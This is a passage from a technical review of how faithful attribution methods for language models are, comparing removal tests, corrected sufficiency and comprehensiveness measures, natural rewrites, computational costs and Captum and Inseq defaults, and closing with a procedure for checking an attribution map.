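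The same map can score well on one measure and badly on the other. If a prompt states the dog's colour twice and either mention is enough, a map with one mention at the top has a comprehensiveness of 0, the worst result, and a sufficiency of 0, the best. Methods that spread their scores over all the evidence tend to do well on comprehensiveness, while methods that pick out a few decisive tokens tend to do well on sufficiency.

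Infidelity tests the size of the scores as well as their order. The tester removes random sets of tokens, predicts each change in the output by adding up the removed tokens' scores, and averages the squared errors. If a map gives "black" 0.6 and "dog" 0.2, the predicted fall in probability from removing both is 0.8. The actual fall in the example is 0.7, so the squared error is 0.01.

### Damaged inputs

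Removal tests share a weakness with leave-one-out, in that the output may change because the damaged text is unusual rather than because the word is missing.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how strange such inputs are for Gemma-2b, a small decoder-only model. They altered the highest-scored tokens of film-review sentences and counted how many altered sentences were less probable than 99% of the originals. If an alteration were harmless, the count would be about 1%. The ranges cover three attribution methods for choosing the tokens:

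| Alteration | Gemma fine-tuned on the task (%) | Instruction-tuned Gemma (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by another language model | 0.4–2.0 | 1.3–10.9 |
| Erasing | 0.3–2.3 | 19.9–81.4 |
| Blocking attention | 0–0.1 | 62.6–80.9 |
| Replacing with a mask token | 0–0.5 | 93.3–98.5 |
| Replacing with an unknown-word token | 0.6–1.8 | 97.3–99.8 |

Nearly every masked sentence was abnormal for the instruction-tuned model, which is closer to what most people use. Far fewer appeared abnormal for the fine-tuned model, but that result may be misleading because a model fine-tuned to output labels may no longer give informative probabilities for ordinary text.

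The problem also affects how the attribution methods rank. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found that the ranking stayed much the same whichever model did the rewriting, but differed considerably under the other alterations.

One remedy is to train the model on text with tokens removed. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that a removal test is valid only if the model was trained on such text. Their company, Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B to reconstruct texts in which a varying share of the tokens was masked, so a test that masks tokens gives it the kind of input it was trained on. This doesn't help explain an existing GPT, Llama or Qwen model. An older proposal is to retrain a model on the texts with tokens removed, but the test results then apply to the retrained model instead of the original.

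### An advantage for methods that remove tokens

No method can beat leave-one-out on a test that removes one token in the same way and measures the same quantity, because the test repeats leave-one-out's calculation. Madsen and colleagues define input attribution as the change in a logit when a mask replaces a token, so a masking method is correct for single tokens by their definition.

The advantage is smaller when the test removes many tokens together, since leave-one-out can miss repeated information. A method may also have a less obvious advantage if it learns from random deletions, as AT2 and ContextCite do, or uses the tester's replacement embedding as its baseline. A good result in a removal test is more convincing when the method had no access to removals, or when the test alters the text in a different way than the method does.

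### Removing tokens at random

Soft-NS and Soft-NC are probabilistic versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness that Zhao and Aletras proposed in 2023 and Zhao and Shan adapted to text generators. They use each score $s_i$, scaled to between 0 and 1, as a probability instead of removing a fixed set of top tokens. Soft-NS keeps token *i*'s embedding with probability $s_i$ and otherwise sets it to zero. Soft-NC does the reverse, setting the embedding to zero with probability $s_i$.

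The change in the prediction is the Hellinger distance between the original next-token distribution *P* and the new one *Q*:

$$H(P, Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_v \big(\sqrt{P(v)} - \sqrt{Q(v)}\big)^2}$$

This is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. With $H_0$ for the distance when all embeddings are zero,

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}$$

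Higher is better for both. The inputs still contain zero vectors, so the method varies the damage without making it natural.

There is a more serious fault, which Huang and Chan (2026) describe in *Grad-ELLM*. A method with higher average scores keeps more of the text in the Soft-NS test, whether or not it ranks the tokens well. They applied the original measures to Llama on the IMDb film reviews and also calculated how many words each method's scores would keep on average:

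| Scores | Words kept | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| Last-layer attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |

Random scores kept about four times as many words as the gradient methods and beat all of them on Soft-NS. The methods rank in nearly the same order by Soft-NS as by number of words kept. Soft-NC doesn't show the same pattern here. In that test, random scores removed far more words than the gradient methods but didn't change the prediction more than they did.

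A map can get 1 on both of the original measures without distinguishing between any two tokens. If it gives every token a score of 1, one test keeps the whole text and the other removes all of it.

### The corrected comparison

Huang and Chan raise all of a map's scores to the same power α, and choose α so that the average equals a target π:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, α = ½ turns the scores 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 into 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The order is unchanged, but the expected number of kept tokens rises from 1.1 to 1.6. Adjusting α in this way makes every method keep the same amount of text on average. The test is repeated for π from 0.05 to 0.95, and the reported score is the area under the resulting curve.

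They applied this to Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on five datasets. IMDb and SST2 are sentiment tasks, BoolQ has yes/no questions about a passage, TellMeWhy asks about characters' motives in short stories, and WikiBio has the model continue a biography. The first version of the paper gives these averages:

| Scores | Llama, sufficiency | Llama, comprehensiveness | Mistral, sufficiency | Mistral, comprehensiveness |
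|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.379 | 1.078 | 0.333 | 0.548 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.278 | 0.430 | 0.307 | 0.354 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.221 | 0.706 | 0.237 | 0.249 |
| Plain gradient | 0.339 | 0.756 | 0.348 | 0.405 |
| Gradient times input | 0.329 | 0.974 | 0.334 | 0.401 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.331 | 0.872 | 0.310 | 0.373 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.339 | 0.906 | 0.335 | 0.399 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.401 | 1.115 | 0.383 | 0.491 |

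None of the established methods in the table beat random scores on comprehensiveness, and on Llama none beat them on sufficiency either. Only Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, beat random scores by more than a narrow margin in three of the four columns, and it did worse than random in the fourth. Huang and Chan suggest that Mistral relies on more of the text, so random damage disrupts it more, but they did not test this.

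Some of the averages include very large values, such as a comprehensiveness of 2.38 for random scores with Llama on BoolQ. A value above 1 means that removing some of the tokens changed the prediction more than removing all of them. This can happen when the prediction from all-zero embeddings is close to the original one, which makes $H_0$ small and inflates the ratio.

Huang and Chan later revised the paper under the title *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. In the revised comparison on the same two models, Grad-ELLM still has the highest average comprehensiveness but no longer leads on sufficiency, where no method dominates. On each model, some established methods still have lower average comprehensiveness than random.

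The revision also adds Llama-3.1 70B and a variant with fixed attention. In the variant, the software stores the attention weights from the undamaged text and reuses them after removing tokens. A removal then takes away the content that a token passed on but does not redirect attention to other tokens. The averages are:

| Scores | Llama 70B, suff. | Llama 70B, comp. | Llama 8B fixed, suff. | Llama 8B fixed, comp. | Mistral 7B fixed, suff. | Mistral 7B fixed, comp. |
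|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.510 | 0.377 | 0.482 | 0.466 | 0.476 | 0.602 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.619 | 0.416 | 0.569 | 0.516 | 0.542 | 0.609 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.593 | 0.378 | 0.574 | 0.532 | 0.533 | 0.609 |
| Plain gradient | 0.603 | 0.385 | 0.575 | 0.516 | 0.553 | 0.644 |
| Gradient times input | 0.595 | 0.372 | 0.582 | 0.523 | 0.551 | 0.611 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.601 | 0.366 | 0.571 | 0.511 | 0.541 | 0.601 |
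| DeepLIFT | 0.590 | 0.370 | 0.584 | 0.526 | 0.551 | 0.609 |
| ReAGent | – | – | 0.506 | 0.443 | 0.487 | 0.622 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.593 | 0.420 | 0.566 | 0.500 | 0.527 | 0.664 |

Every method now beats random on sufficiency. Attention leads on the 70B model, DeepLIFT on Llama 8B and the plain gradient on Mistral, mostly by tiny margins. On comprehensiveness, the three gradient methods other than the plain gradient score below random on the 70B model. ReAGent stays close to random in most columns, but Huang and Chan ran it with a reduced search, so these figures may understate its faithfulness.

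Even an average over five datasets can depend on one of them. Grad-ELLM comes first on average comprehensiveness for Mistral with fixed attention because it scores 1.08 on SST2. Without SST2, it would come sixth of the nine.

Grad-ELLM also had an advantage over the other methods. In the revised version, Huang and Chan chose the number of layers it combines separately for each dataset and model, using the same measures they then reported.

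Even with the correction, two maps that order tokens identically can get different results, so the measures don't test ranking alone. Huang and Chan intend this, since they want scores to work as probabilities of importance. But gradients and attention weights weren't meant to be such probabilities, so a poor result may mean that a method ranks tokens badly, or only that its scores are unevenly spread.

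### Which task, not only which test

Huang and Chan also ran ordinary deletion tests, removing tokens in steps of 5% and recording how often the model's label changed. In this version a higher area is better, because removing the top tokens should change the label early. The results for film reviews and for questions about a passage were quite different:

| Scores | Llama, IMDb | Llama, BoolQ | Mistral, IMDb | Mistral, BoolQ |
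|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.177 | 0.229 | 0.189 | 0.234 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.257 | 0.239 | 0.272 | 0.278 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.262 | 0.249 | 0.242 | 0.258 |
| Plain gradient | 0.168 | 0.296 | 0.190 | 0.306 |
| Gradient times input | 0.193 | 0.296 | 0.195 | 0.302 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.169 | 0.285 | 0.173 | 0.281 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.196 | 0.296 | 0.197 | 0.304 |
| ReAGent | 0.182 | 0.230 | 0.180 | 0.234 |
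| Grad-ELLM | 0.215 | 0.267 | 0.230 | 0.266 |

The plain gradient was no better than random on the reviews but among the best methods on the questions. Attention and Value Zeroing led on the reviews. Huang and Chan acknowledge that removal tests may favour Value Zeroing, but these tests don't favour attention in the same way.

This pattern extends beyond the deletion test. Together, the two versions of the paper report 14 comparisons between the plain gradient and last-layer attention on each dataset, using insertion, deletion, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The gradient wins all 14 on BoolQ, while attention wins 11 of the 14 on IMDb. The comparisons share models and texts, so they are not independent. Still, the task predicts the winner better than the metric does, and averaging over tasks hides this.

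### HETA and the uncorrected measures

HETA, the method that Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues proposed in April 2026, combines three calculations:

$$s_i = M_i \left(\tfrac{1}{2} S_i + \tfrac{1}{2} K_i\right)$$

$M_i$ is token *i*'s share of an attention rollout that gives more weight to larger value vectors. $K_i$ is a leave-one-out score, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without the token masked. $S_i$ estimates the curvature of the target's log-probability, meaning how fast its gradient changes as the token's embedding changes. The software computes this estimate from products of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) and random vectors, because the full matrix would be far too large to compute.

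The curvature term is meant to find influence that the gradient misses because of saturation. But the example Pramanik and colleagues use, $\log(1 + e^z)$ for a very negative *z*, doesn't support the argument well. At *z* = −10, the slope and the second derivative are both about 0.00005, so both miss the rise that begins further along the curve.

The HETA paper compares its method with nine others on GPT-J 6B, Phi-3-Medium and Llama-3.1 70B, using Soft-NC and Soft-NS without the correction. HETA came first in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and measure, often by a factor of five or more. On LongRA, which places distracting sentences between two related words, HETA's Soft-NC for GPT-J was 10.3, compared with 1.68 for ReAGent.

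Several features of these numbers make them hard to rely on:

- Some Soft-NC and Soft-NS values are negative, which the formulas above cannot produce, so the measures must differ from Huang and Chan's in some way.
- On Llama-3.1 70B, four methods have exactly the same Soft-NC on all three datasets. For attention rollout it is −1.48 each time.
- The table has no row for random scores and doesn't give the number of tokens that each method kept. HETA's lead could therefore come partly from higher average scores.

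Pramanik and colleagues write that ReAGent consistently ranks second, but it does so in only five of the 18 columns. It also ranks second on all four models in another test that joins part of a story to a science passage and asks a question about the science. The measure adds up the scores of important tokens in the science passage and subtracts those in the story. Two GPT models labelled the relevant words, so the test concerns plausibility more than faithfulness. HETA's scores are never negative and are supposed to add up to one within each text, so the measure should not exceed 1, but the reported results for HETA go up to 5.1.

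They also found that HETA's scores changed less than those of other methods when they added noise to the embeddings or rewrote an active sentence as a passive one. Stability is useful, but it isn't evidence of faithfulness, because scores that never changed would also be stable.

ReAGent performs well here but close to random in the corrected comparison. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the models, settings and measures all differ, but together they make its second place weak evidence for using it.

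### Seven prompts for Probabilistic Attribution

Shilpika and colleagues also tested their own method, which averages over possible replacements for a token. In May 2026 they compared it with gradient times input, Gradient SHAP, LIME, occlusion and ReAGent on six models, using the deletion, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity metrics. They conclude that in most cases their method did better than the alternatives or came close to them.

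The evidence is thin, since it comes from the same seven prompts and small models as their other results. ReAGent did not run on Llama in their software, so that comparison is incomplete. Their deletion test also replaced tokens instead of removing them, which may favor methods that compute scores by replacing tokens.

### Planting the answer

Some tests plant a shortcut in the training data instead of ranking methods by removing tokens. A tester can add a nonsense word to every positive film review in a training set and train a classifier on the result. If the classifier then labels any review with that word as positive, the tester knows which token decided the output, and a faithful method should give it the highest score. Bastings and colleagues tested attribution for text classifiers this way in 2022. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite their conclusion that how far an explanation can be trusted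 depends on both the task and the model.

A planted shortcut is closer to a known right answer than human annotations are, because the tester can verify that the model uses it. But the test involves a model trained for the purpose and an unusually simple decision, so a method that finds one decisive nonsense word may still fail when a generated answer depends on a combination of several facts.

### Natural rewrites

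Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh kept the idea of changing the top tokens but had another language model, the editor, write natural replacements. They fine-tuned GPT-J and two Pythia models to fill gaps in a text so that it fits a given label. The test has four steps:

1. Gemma-2b labels a text, and an attribution method explains why it preferred this label to the next most likely one.
2. The software masks the 10% of tokens with the highest scores.
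3. The editor fills the gaps with words that suit the other label.
4. If Gemma's label doesn't change, the software masks another 10% and tries again, up to 50%.

A good method should let the editor change the label with few masked tokens. The table gives the average percentage for the fine-tuned Gemma on 200 texts from each dataset, averaged over the three editors. Lower is better:

| Method | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
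|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L1) | 33.5 | 30.6 | 44.0 |
| Gradient norm (L2) | 33.9 | 31.3 | 43.6 |
| Occlusion | 35.2 | 33.3 | 42.6 |
| Gradient times input, signed | 41.0 | 36.3 | 43.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.1 | 43.4 | 44.8 |
| Kernel SHAP | 45.0 | 43.8 | 44.9 |
| Random | 45.0 | 43.2 | 44.7 |

On the two sentiment datasets, the gradient norm was best and occlusion came close. Integrated gradients and Kernel SHAP did no better than random scores. Integrated gradients may have done poorly because of the settings used. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh averaged over only five points from a zero baseline, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed at least 20.

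The test is not very informative on AG News, a task of sorting articles into four topics, because all the averages are close to the 50% limit, which is also the value for any text whose label never changed. With the instruction-tuned Gemma, the simple methods were generally less effective. In both cases the model chose among a few labels, so the results don't directly apply to longer generated text.

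Natural rewriting also raises a new problem, because the test measures which positions are useful for changing the output, and these do not always hold the words that produced it. If a review says that a film is "really good", the editor can change its sentiment by replacing "really" with "not". A map that ranks "really" first then scores well, even if that word hardly affected the original prediction.

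Tan and colleagues, who used AttnLRP to diagnose benchmark failures, applied a similar test to mistakes. They counted how many of the highest-scored tokens they had to mask before the model stopped preferring the wrong token. This count is easy to understand and relates directly to the mistake. But masking again creates unnatural inputs, so the mistake may disappear only because the prompt has become hard to read.

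### Which rankings recur

Signed gradient times input performs poorly across tests, which is the most consistent result for any single method. It needed more changes than the gradient norm on both sentiment datasets in the rewriting test, did little better than chance in Arras and colleagues' verb test, and came last in the word-alignment tests before smoothing. Versions that use a norm did not perform poorly as consistently, and the unsigned form was competitive in the Jacobian Scopes experiments.

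Occlusion also does well in different kinds of tests. It came close to the best method when an editor rewrote the text, which is better evidence than winning a deletion test. In Li and colleagues' translation experiment, it selected the most informative words. Its main weakness is still repeated information, and none of these tests measures that separately.

Integrated gradients ranks differently from test to test. It matched random scores in the rewriting test. For Llama 70B, it ranked below random scores on comprehensiveness but third on sufficiency. Its results depend heavily on the number of points, the baseline and the model. Attention is just as variable. It ranked first on sufficiency for Llama 70B, but ranked below random scores on both smaller models in the first version of the same paper.

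ReAGent ranks differently across studies. When Walker and Ewetz used it to fill CAGE's tables, it matched simple perturbation on the deletion test. It came second in part of the HETA evaluation and was close to random in the corrected comparison.

The comparisons by Huang and Chan, Pramanik and colleagues, Shilpika and colleagues, and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh leave out relevance propagation, so AttnLRP's strong results were not checked there with natural rewrites or with the same amount of retained text. Those results come from other tests, several of them by AttnLRP's own developers.

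Each of the three 2026 papers introduced an attribution method and reported that it ranked first or close to first on the measures the paper emphasized. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, who had no attribution method of their own to promote, found that the gradient norm, one of the oldest and simplest methods, did best in their sentiment tests.

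## What do the methods cost, and how should they be run?

The computation an attribution needs depends on what the analyst can read from the model and how many times the model has to run. A forward pass runs the model on a text once. With the weights frozen, a backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass.

Suppose that a prompt has 2,000 tokens in 100 sentences and that the answer has 200 tokens. The analyst can explain the summed log-probability of the whole answer or compute a separate row of scores for each answer token:

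| Method | Access | Passes for the whole answer | Passes for separate rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, gradient times input | Weights | 1 backward | 200 backward |
| AttnLRP, CP-LRP | Weights and editable code | 1 backward | 200 backward |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | Weights | 50 backward | 10,000 backward |
| Attention weights | Attention maps | 1 forward | The same pass |
| AT2 | Attention maps | 1 forward, after about 64,000 to fit the model's coefficients | The same pass |
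| Leave-one-out by token | Log-probabilities | 2,000 forward | The same passes |
| Leave-one-out by sentence | Log-probabilities | 100 forward | The same passes |
| Shapley sampling by sentence | Log-probabilities | 100 forward per random order | The same passes |
| ContextCite by sentence | Log-probabilities | 32 forward | The same passes |
| Comparing sampled answers by sentence | Text only | 100 × the number of samples, each a newly generated answer | Not available |

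Every backward pass also needs the results of a forward pass, and leave-one-out needs one extra run on the unchanged prompt.

Gradients need by far the least compute to explain the whole answer with one score per prompt token. The difference is much smaller when each answer token gets its own row of scores. Each forward pass on a changed prompt gives the log-probabilities of all 200 answer tokens, so removing 100 sentences one at a time fills a table of 200 rows and 100 columns. Gradients need 200 backward passes to fill 200 rows, although their columns are single tokens rather than sentences.

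With signed scores, the single pass loses only the breakdown by answer token. For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the scores for the summed log-probability equal the sum of the 200 rows. Gradient norms don't add up this way, because gradients for different answer tokens can cancel.

ReAGent explains one answer token at a time. Zhao and Shan measured 108 to 364 rounds per run, so three runs for each of 200 tokens would take roughly 65,000 to 218,000 rounds. This is only a rough guide, because they used older models and different prompts.

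Leave-one-out scores the original answer after a changed prompt, so the analyst needs a service that returns log-probabilities for supplied text, not only for text it has generated itself. If the service returns only text, the analyst has to sample new answers. Taking 20 samples for the original prompt and for each of 100 changed prompts would require 2,020 answers, or about 400,000 tokens. Asking the model what it relied on would take much less computation, but Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, found that eleven frontier models identified whether a user's suggestion had influenced their answer with a balanced accuracy of only 0.50 to 0.66, where guessing gives 0.50.

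### Memory

Backpropagation uses intermediate results from every layer, so the software has to keep them until the backward pass. Removal methods run only forward passes, which can discard most of a layer's results once the next layer has used them. They can handle longer prompts than gradient methods on the same hardware. Gradient checkpointing narrows this gap by storing only some of the results and recalculating the others during the backward pass, which takes more time.

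Integrated gradients uses even more memory if the software processes many points on the path at once. In an example for the Inseq library, Sarti and colleagues run GPT-2 with 500 steps in batches of 50. In the case above, processing the 50 points in batches of 5 instead of all at once would need about a tenth of the memory for intermediate results. The number of passes would be the same, and so would the scores, apart from rounding.

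The output can also be large. Inseq stores one number per embedding entry for each pair of input and generated tokens before it combines the entries. Llama-3.1 8B has 4,096 entries per embedding vector, so 2,000 prompt tokens and 200 answer tokens give 1.6 billion numbers, or 6.6 GB at four bytes each. *Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2024) describes start and end positions that limit attribution to part of the answer. For a ten-token phrase, integrated gradients takes 500 backward passes instead of the 10,000 needed for all 200 tokens, and the stored output is also 20 times smaller.

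### Fast attention kernels

Attention maps grow with the square of the text's length. Llama-3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so at two bytes per weight, its complete maps take about 10 GB for a 2,200-token text. They would take 314 GB for 12,374 tokens, the average input length in Tan and colleagues' tests of agents. An analyst can save a lot of memory by computing only the rows used to predict the answer, which take 0.9 GB for a 200-token answer in the 2,200-token text.

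Gradient and removal methods work with fast attention kernels such as FlashAttention. These kernels don't store the attention weights, so methods that read the weights need them computed separately or by a slower implementation. The kernel can also break a method that doesn't read the weights. According to Inseq's change log, Value Zeroing did not work with PyTorch's fast attention function, the default for models such as Gemma, until a fix after version 0.6.0. Until then, users had to load the model with the slower "eager" implementation.

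Long prompts can exceed software limits too. Tan and colleagues note that TransformerLens, a library for studying model internals, allows 2,048 tokens by default for Qwen3 models. The prompt and answer in the example exceed that limit.

### Reduced precision

Quantization saves memory by storing each of a model's weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. In an example from the release notes collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of inseq*, Inseq attributes the output of an 8-bit GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters using less than 6 GB of graphics memory.

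The scores then apply to the quantized model, which may behave differently from the original. Tan and colleagues report that logits can differ by up to about 0.5 between 8-bit and 16-bit versions. If "noir" leads "sombre" by only 0.3, the two versions may rank different words first. This is one reason they analysed only failures in which the wrong token led by more than 1. To explain a deployed model, an analyst should run it at the precision used in deployment.

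Rounding also limits how small an effect leave-one-out can detect. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 can represent numbers between 8 and 16 only in steps of 0.0625. If removing a word lowers a logit from 9 to 8.98, the stored value is still 9 and the word gets a score of zero. Converting the logits to 32 bits afterwards does not recover the difference.

### Special tokens

The marker at the start of a sequence, a common attention sink, can take most of the total attribution score. If scores add up to one and the marker gets 0.6, "black" may get only 0.3 even though it ranks first among the words. Tan and colleagues exclude special tokens and divide the other scores by the largest absolute value among them. This makes the map easier to read without changing the order of the words. But the excluded share should be reported, because a map with 60% of its total on the marker is a much less complete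 explanation than one with 5%.

### What Captum and Inseq support

Sarti and colleagues released Inseq 0.7.0 in February 2026, with interactive displays and new ways to aggregate scores. Captum's newest version appears to be 0.8.0, from 2025. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum* lists nothing later, and EasyBuild's software catalogue entry, *captum*, still showed 0.8.0 as the newest version in August 2026.

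For text generators, Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* documents leave-one-out, exact and sampled Shapley values, LIME and Kernel SHAP. The last two explain only the answer as a whole. Captum also supports integrated gradients, gradient times input and Gradient SHAP, but not the plain gradient norm, which did best in Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's sentiment tests. Inseq does support the gradient norm, and its 2024 list also includes DeepLIFT, attention weights, Value Zeroing and ReAGent. Neither list includes relevance propagation, so AttnLRP requires separate software such as LXT.

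The two libraries' defaults differ in ways that change the results. The settings for Inseq are those documented up to version 0.6.0:

| Setting | Captum | Inseq |
|---|---|---|
| Explained quantity | Log-probability | Probability |
| Combining embedding entries | Signed sum | Norm |
| Rescaling | None | Scores for each generated token add up to one |
| Scores for the prefix | Discarded | Included for decoder-only models, on request for encoder-decoder models |
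| Replacement for removed text | Empty text, for segments of a template | Unknown-word token |
| Attention weights | Not offered | Average over all heads and layers |

Captum's signed scores can show that a token counted against the output, but Inseq's gradient scores are never negative. Inseq and CAGE also both rescale their scores, which hides how much the input mattered in total.

The choice between probability and log-probability makes no difference to Inseq's rescaled gradient norms, but it can change the ranking with integrated gradients.

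Captum can also explain the probability of a whole answer, but this is a poor choice for long answers. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, so all the scores will be tiny. The log-probability is about −45, which is easier to work with.

Inseq's default replacement deserves particular caution, because the unknown-word token produced the most abnormal inputs for the instruction-tuned Gemma in Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's tests.

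### Defaults that are easy to miss

If the user doesn't supply an answer, Captum has the model generate at most 25 tokens, always choosing the most probable one. In the example above, Captum would explain at most an eighth of the answer, and the text might differ from what the user originally saw. Supplying the original answer avoids both problems. Passing it as token numbers is safer than passing it as text, because some tokenizers add a start marker when they convert text to tokens. The code in Captum's tutorial *Llama2 LLM Attribution* skips this marker so that it doesn't count as part of the answer.

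For removal methods, Captum by default processes the answer one token at a time, as in normal generation. Removing each of 2,000 prompt tokens therefore takes 400,000 calls to the model, although with caching most of them process only one new token. A setting that processes the prompt and answer together reduces this to 2,000 calls, but according to the documentation the logits may differ slightly. For gradient methods, Captum's published code always computes a separate row for each answer token and then adds the rows. An analyst who wants only the total would have to write the single-pass version.

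Miglani and colleagues describe support in Captum for explaining custom quantities, but the current documentation for removal methods lists only log-probability and probability. An analyst can still compute a contrastive attribution by running leave-one-out on the log-probability of each of the two candidate tokens and subtracting one map from the other. Sarti and colleagues' library has contrastive quantities built in.

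Defaults also change between versions. According to Ecosyste.ms, Inseq switched from signed sums to norms in version 0.3.3. That version also averaged attention over the heads of the last layer, whereas the later documentation describes an average over all layers. The same command can produce a different map after an update, so any report of the results should include the version number.

### Checking a map

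Suppose that a model's summary contains an invented date, and a map of the 100 source sentences gives sentences 12, 37 and 80 the highest scores. The following procedure tests whether the model relied on them:

1. **Save the setup.** Keep the exact tokens of the prompt and answer, and record the model version and its precision.
2. **Fix the explained quantity and the unit.** Here the quantity could be the summed log-probability of the date's tokens, and the unit is a sentence. If the correct date is known, the difference between the two dates' log-probabilities is more specific.
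3. **Report the other settings.** These include the baseline, how the software combined embedding entries or tokens, whether it kept the signs, and what it did with special tokens. For integrated gradients, check that the scores add up to the change in the output, and increase the number of steps if they don't.
4. **Draw random rankings.** Choose, for example, 19 random sets of three sentences, with about as many tokens in total as the top three.
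5. **Remove the top-ranked sentences.** Compare the fall in the date's log-probability with the fall after removing each random set. Then have the model write new summaries and see whether the date disappears.

If the map were no better than random, its top three sentences would beat all 19 random sets only about once in 20 attempts. The last step is necessary because a large fall in log-probability may not change the answer. A fall of 1 cuts the probability to 37% of its previous value, but the same date may still be the most likely output. If the software samples its output, the analyst should compare several summaries from each version of the prompt.

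For a map made with leave-one-out, step 5 should use a different kind of removal. Replacing each sentence with a natural one on another subject would be a more independent test than deleting it again. If the model still generates the date, another sentence may contain the same information, so the analyst can look for repetitions and remove them together. If the date still appears after that, the model probably didn't take it from those sentences.

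Sarti and colleagues did a simple version of this check on a small language model that was given a question and retrieved documents. The attribution suggested that the documents had not influenced the answer, so they removed the documents and asked again. The model still answered correctly, which supports the attribution. In Captum's tutorial, integrated gradients ranks "lives" as the most important word in "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer" for a continuation about Dave's hobbies. The tutorial does not test this ranking, although replacing "lives", "Palm Coast" and "lawyer" in turn would take only three more runs.

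The test can be just as quick for a single wrong token. In Tan and colleagues' study of benchmark failures, masking an average of about two of the highest-scored tokens was enough to stop the model from preferring the wrong token. In the invented-date example, scoring the original prompt, the map's top set and the 19 random sets takes 21 forward passes, about a fifth of what leave-one-out needs for all 100 sentences.
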